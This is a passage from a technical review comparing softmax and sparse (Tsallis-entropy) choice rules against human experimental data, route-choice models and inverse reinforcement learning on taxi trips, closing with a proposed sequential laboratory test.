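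In the fourth experiment, accuracy depended on how hard the screen was to read. It rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball by which the count differed from 50, although the reward for a correct answer was the same. No rule based only on action values can produce this pattern. An analyst who used such a rule would infer that subjects cared less about being right when the count was close to 50.

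The published version of the study, Dean and Neligh (2023), again concludes that costs linear in Shannon entropy don't fit, but that costs allowing a more flexible response to incentives do. An earlier working paper, *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, also found that subjects respond less to incentives than the Shannon model implies. It adds little independent support, because it belongs to the same research programme and Dean and Neligh's study includes the material the two shared.

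### Zeros that don't mark bad actions

Some of Dean and Neligh's subjects stopped taking an action altogether. In the third experiment, 54 subjects said whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls, and Dean and Neligh varied the probability of 47 from 50 to 85 per cent. Under Shannon attention costs, a person should stop looking once one state is likely enough, and always give the more likely answer.

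Dean and Neligh used each subject's accuracy at even odds to predict whether the subject would ever give the less likely answer at uneven odds. Among subjects predicted never to give it, 33 to 46 per cent never did in 50 trials. Among those predicted to give both answers, only 3 to 14 per cent never gave the less likely one. The groups were small, with 8 to 28 subjects each, and a subject who never gave the less likely answer in 50 trials could still have had a 5 per cent chance of giving it on each trial. Still, the difference was in the predicted direction at all three uneven odds.

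Sparsemax fits these zeros poorly, because the action subjects dropped was the correct one in 15 to 40 per cent of trials. They dropped it because they didn't expect it to be worth checking. An analyst who knew what was on the screen and assumed sparsemax would conclude that these subjects disliked the correct answer whenever the less likely state occurred.

In the second experiment, a model in which the subject gathers no information best described 29 per cent of subjects. Dean and Neligh report that many of them finished very quickly and almost always made the same choice. They chose one of two equally good answers with probability close to zero, which no regularizer that treats actions alike would predict.

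The first experiment tested how adding an action to the menu changes people's choices. Its 28 subjects could take a sure 50 points or choose action b, which paid 30 or 40 points in the first state and 52 or 55 in the second. The gain from b was too small to justify much counting. Dean and Neligh then added a third action that paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second, which gave subjects a reason to find out the state. Once they had done so, they chose b more often in the second state, where it was the best action, and its probability there rose from 28 to 56 per cent.

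Shannon and Tsallis regularizers both rule out such an increase when the values stay the same, so the result is evidence against both as descriptions of people who have to discover the values. Fosgerau and Rehbeck cite experiments from 1982 and 1989 in which improving one option led people to choose a different one more often. No value of q can produce this behavior, because under an additive regularizer, improving one option never raises the probability of choosing another.

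### Lapses and repeated choices

People also make errors that have nothing to do with value or attention, such as pressing the wrong key. These lapses contradict sparsemax's exact zeros, but they can also be far more common on easy trials than softmax predicts. Suppose someone errs on at least 1% of trials, however easy the choice. At a gap of 7, softmax with λ = 1 predicts less than a tenth of that error rate. An error on an easy trial is therefore not evidence for softmax over sparsemax.

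Once the analyst allows for lapses, the test is whether the error rate stops falling at a finite gap. With a lapse floor of 1 per cent and the λ values from the table, sparsemax predicts an error rate of 1 per cent at a gap of 4, and softmax predicts 2.8 per cent. Telling these apart reliably takes several hundred trials, whereas two dozen were enough at a gap of 2 without lapses.

Choices between lotteries avoid the problem of reading a screen, because subjects know the prizes and their probabilities. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people in the UK and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries and presented each menu five times without feedback. Subjects could decline to choose, at a small expected cost, but seldom did.

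By the last round, the choices of 57.5 per cent of subjects fitted some strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first round. About a quarter of subjects chose consistently in all 75 decisions, and about half of these switched between lotteries in a way that suggested indifference.

A quarter of subjects made no inconsistent choices, but small error rates could produce this result without any option having zero probability. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of an inconsistency, 22 per cent of people would make 75 decisions without one. Comparing rounds is more informative. If every subject had the same 57.5 per cent chance of being consistent in a given round, only about 6 per cent would be consistent in all five, compared with the quarter observed overall. The two criteria aren't identical, since the overall one allows ties, but the difference is large enough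 to suggest that some people are much more consistent than others. If so, a single λ for all demonstrators would be wrong whatever the value of q.

The improvement over rounds is a problem for a fixed λ too. The number of subjects who violated first-order stochastic dominance, by choosing a lottery that was worse on any reasonable view, also fell. Demonstrations from someone still learning a task could therefore mix choices with quite different error rates, and the early ones might include actions that person would later never take.

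### Mixing on purpose

Switching between options is not always a mistake. Fosgerau and Rehbeck summarize three studies of people who seem to randomize deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question several times in a row and found that they varied their answers. Because the repetitions were consecutive, a change of taste or new information is unlikely to explain the variation. Agranov and colleagues (2020) found that people randomize in similar ways when they play games and when they decide alone.

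In the third study, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose mixtures of lotteries, and these mixtures were positively correlated with the same people's repeated decisions. Someone who gives a lottery no weight in the mixture directly reports a zero probability, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer it from thousands of trials.

Evidence that people deliberately mix their choices supports reading a regularizer literally, as a preference for spreading probability across actions. It does not favour one entropy over another, because softmax and sparsemax choosers both mix between options of similar value. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to widen the difference in value between the lotteries and see whether the probability of choosing the worse one falls to zero or only becomes small.

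### Travel choices

Traffic researchers have a practical reason to want models that give some routes zero probability. A street grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and far more routes with detours. Softmax gives all of them positive probability. Fosgerau and colleagues proposed a perturbed-utility model of route choice in 2022, and Lin and colleagues describe a later version in which the flow of travellers into each junction must match the flow out. If the penalty on each road has a finite slope at zero flow, a road far enough out of the way gets no travellers, and neither does any route that uses it.

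A data set of 2,000 trips can contain at most 2,000 different routes, so nearly all routes would be missing from it even if every driver followed softmax. Their absence is therefore not in itself evidence for a sparse model. The trips that do appear test the model more strictly, because none of them should use a road to which it gives zero flow. The model also predicts that closing a good road will bring some unused roads into use, while the least attractive ones stay empty.

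Lin and colleagues come closer to estimating the regularizer from travellers' choices. They build it as a weighted combination of simple convex functions and estimate the weights together with the travellers' values. On Swissmetro, a widely used Swiss survey of transport choices, this method predicted the choices of people left out of the fitting significantly better than softmax.

Lin and colleagues' result suggests that the Shannon penalty is not the best one for these travellers. It doesn't show that any choice probability was zero, because they measured the improvement by the Brier score, which only mildly penalizes a model for giving zero probability to an option someone chose. They also tried a version that groups similar options, and it did almost exactly as well as the ungrouped one. So in this survey, the gain seems to have come from the shape of the penalty on single options, not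 from accounting for similarity between options.

### Overlapping routes and a different λ in each state

Similarity between routes can matter a great deal. In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) start from three routes with the same total reward of −5. One is separate, and the other two share a first road with reward −4 before splitting onto separate roads with reward −1 each. Softmax with the usual recursion gives every route a probability of one third.

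Ziebart and colleagues intended this result in their taxi model. Mai and colleagues object that the two overlapping routes are almost the same route when they differ only over a very short stretch. A driver would then see two options, so the probabilities should approach one half for the separate route and one quarter for each overlapping route.

The proposed solution generalizes causal entropy by giving the agent −log G(π(a|s)|s) at each step instead of −log π(a|s), where G is an increasing function that can differ between states. The slope of log G with respect to the probability p must equal μ(s)/p for some positive number μ(s). This forces G to be a power of p times a constant for each state, so the bonus is −μ(s) log π(a|s) minus another constant for that state. The model is therefore Shannon entropy with a separate regularization strength for each state. With the constants set to zero,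 the optimal policy is the softmax policy with the usual recursion for V, except that μ(s) replaces λ. Every action therefore keeps a positive probability, so the policy is never sparse. The slope requirement also excludes Tsallis entropy except at q = 1, because the slope for Tsallis entropy would be proportional to p^(q−2).

In the example, the fork at the end of the shared road adds μ log 2 to the value of taking that road, instead of log 2, where μ is the strength at that fork. If the strength everywhere else is 1, the driver takes the separate route with probability 1/(1 + 2^μ). This is one third at μ = 1, 0.41 at μ = 0.5, and close to one half when μ is near zero.

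The odds between two routes now also depend on the other routes. With μ = 0.5, Mai and colleagues raise the reward of one branch after the fork from −4 to 0 and compare the route through the other branch with the separate route. These two routes have equal rewards throughout, but their odds fall from 1 to about 0.4 (the formula gives 0.35). Ordinary softmax would keep the odds at 1.

μ(s) sets both how much the driver values a fork and how carefully the driver chooses there. If one branch is better than the other by 0.1, the driver takes it 52 per cent of the time at μ = 1 and 88 per cent of the time at μ = 0.05. But someone who regards two overlapping routes as practically the same should care little about which branch to take. The model can't represent a driver who gives no extra value to such a fork and also picks a branch almost at random, although this is the case that motivated it.

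Mai and colleagues tested the model on 1,832 taxi trips through a network of 7,288 road links. The reward depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant, and μ(s) depended on the number of roads into and out of each link and on a measure of how much routes overlap there. They fitted both models to 80 per cent of the trips and tested them on the rest:

| Measure on the test trips | Softmax, one strength | Softmax, a strength for each state |
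|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average share of the trip that the likeliest route matched | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Trips matched at 90% or more | 63.5% | 67.1% |

There were about 366 test trips, so the typical probability that the model gave to the driver's actual route rose from about 21 to 24 per cent. The improvement in the last row is about 13 trips. Mai and colleagues report neither standard errors nor results for other splits of the data. The better model has more parameters, but its advantage on the test trips suggests that these captured a real pattern. That pattern could be overlap, or drivers being more predictable at some junctions than at others. Either would show up as a varying μ(s).

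Their second test used an artificial demonstrator who always takes an optimal action on a grid of 25 squares, where one move in five doesn't go as intended. This is the sparsest kind of demonstrator, and neither model can match it exactly. Giving each square its own strength raised the log-likelihood on 40 test paths from −533 to −242. Both models had the same most likely path, so they matched the test paths equally well.

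The size of this gain is surprising, because ordinary softmax can come close to deterministic choice if the fitted rewards are large enough. The result may depend on how well each fitting procedure converged. Mai and colleagues didn't include a comparison with a sparse rule, which would have been informative because sparsemax becomes fully deterministic at a finite λ.

### What a sequential test would need

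None of these studies estimates a Tsallis index from human demonstrations of a sequential task. Dean and Neligh estimate an index, but from single choices. Mai and colleagues use human sequences but keep Shannon entropy. In the imitation experiments that used Tsallis entropy, by Lee and colleagues and by Jeon and colleagues, the experts were artificial.

The available results are also mixed. Dean and Neligh's subjects kept making errors at stakes where softmax predicts almost none, which favours an index below 1. Dohmen and Gerasimou found many people whose choices contained no inconsistency, which fits a sparse rule or a softmax rule with a small λ. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. When people have to work out which action is better, a larger reward helps only if it leads them to look harder, whereas people who can see what is on offer may avoid poor options without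 much effort.

Taxi records are weak evidence on this question because the analyst has to estimate the drivers' values from the same choices used to test the choice rule. If the assumed rule is wrong, errors in the estimated values can make it fit the choices better than it would with the true values. A laboratory task with announced payoffs would avoid this problem. At the last step, no later choices remain, so the experimenter knows the action values and can estimate q, λ and the lapse rate for each person from choices near the cutoff.

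The earlier steps would then test how people plan. Suppose that two roads have the same reward, but one later forks into two equally good roads. With the λ values from the table, a soft MDP predicts that a person takes the forking road 67 per cent of the time, and a sparse MDP predicts 62.5 per cent. Someone who gives no value to having options takes it half the time. Fewer than a hundred trials per person could distinguish 67 per cent from 50 per cent, but distinguishing 67 per cent from 62.5 per cent would take several hundred.
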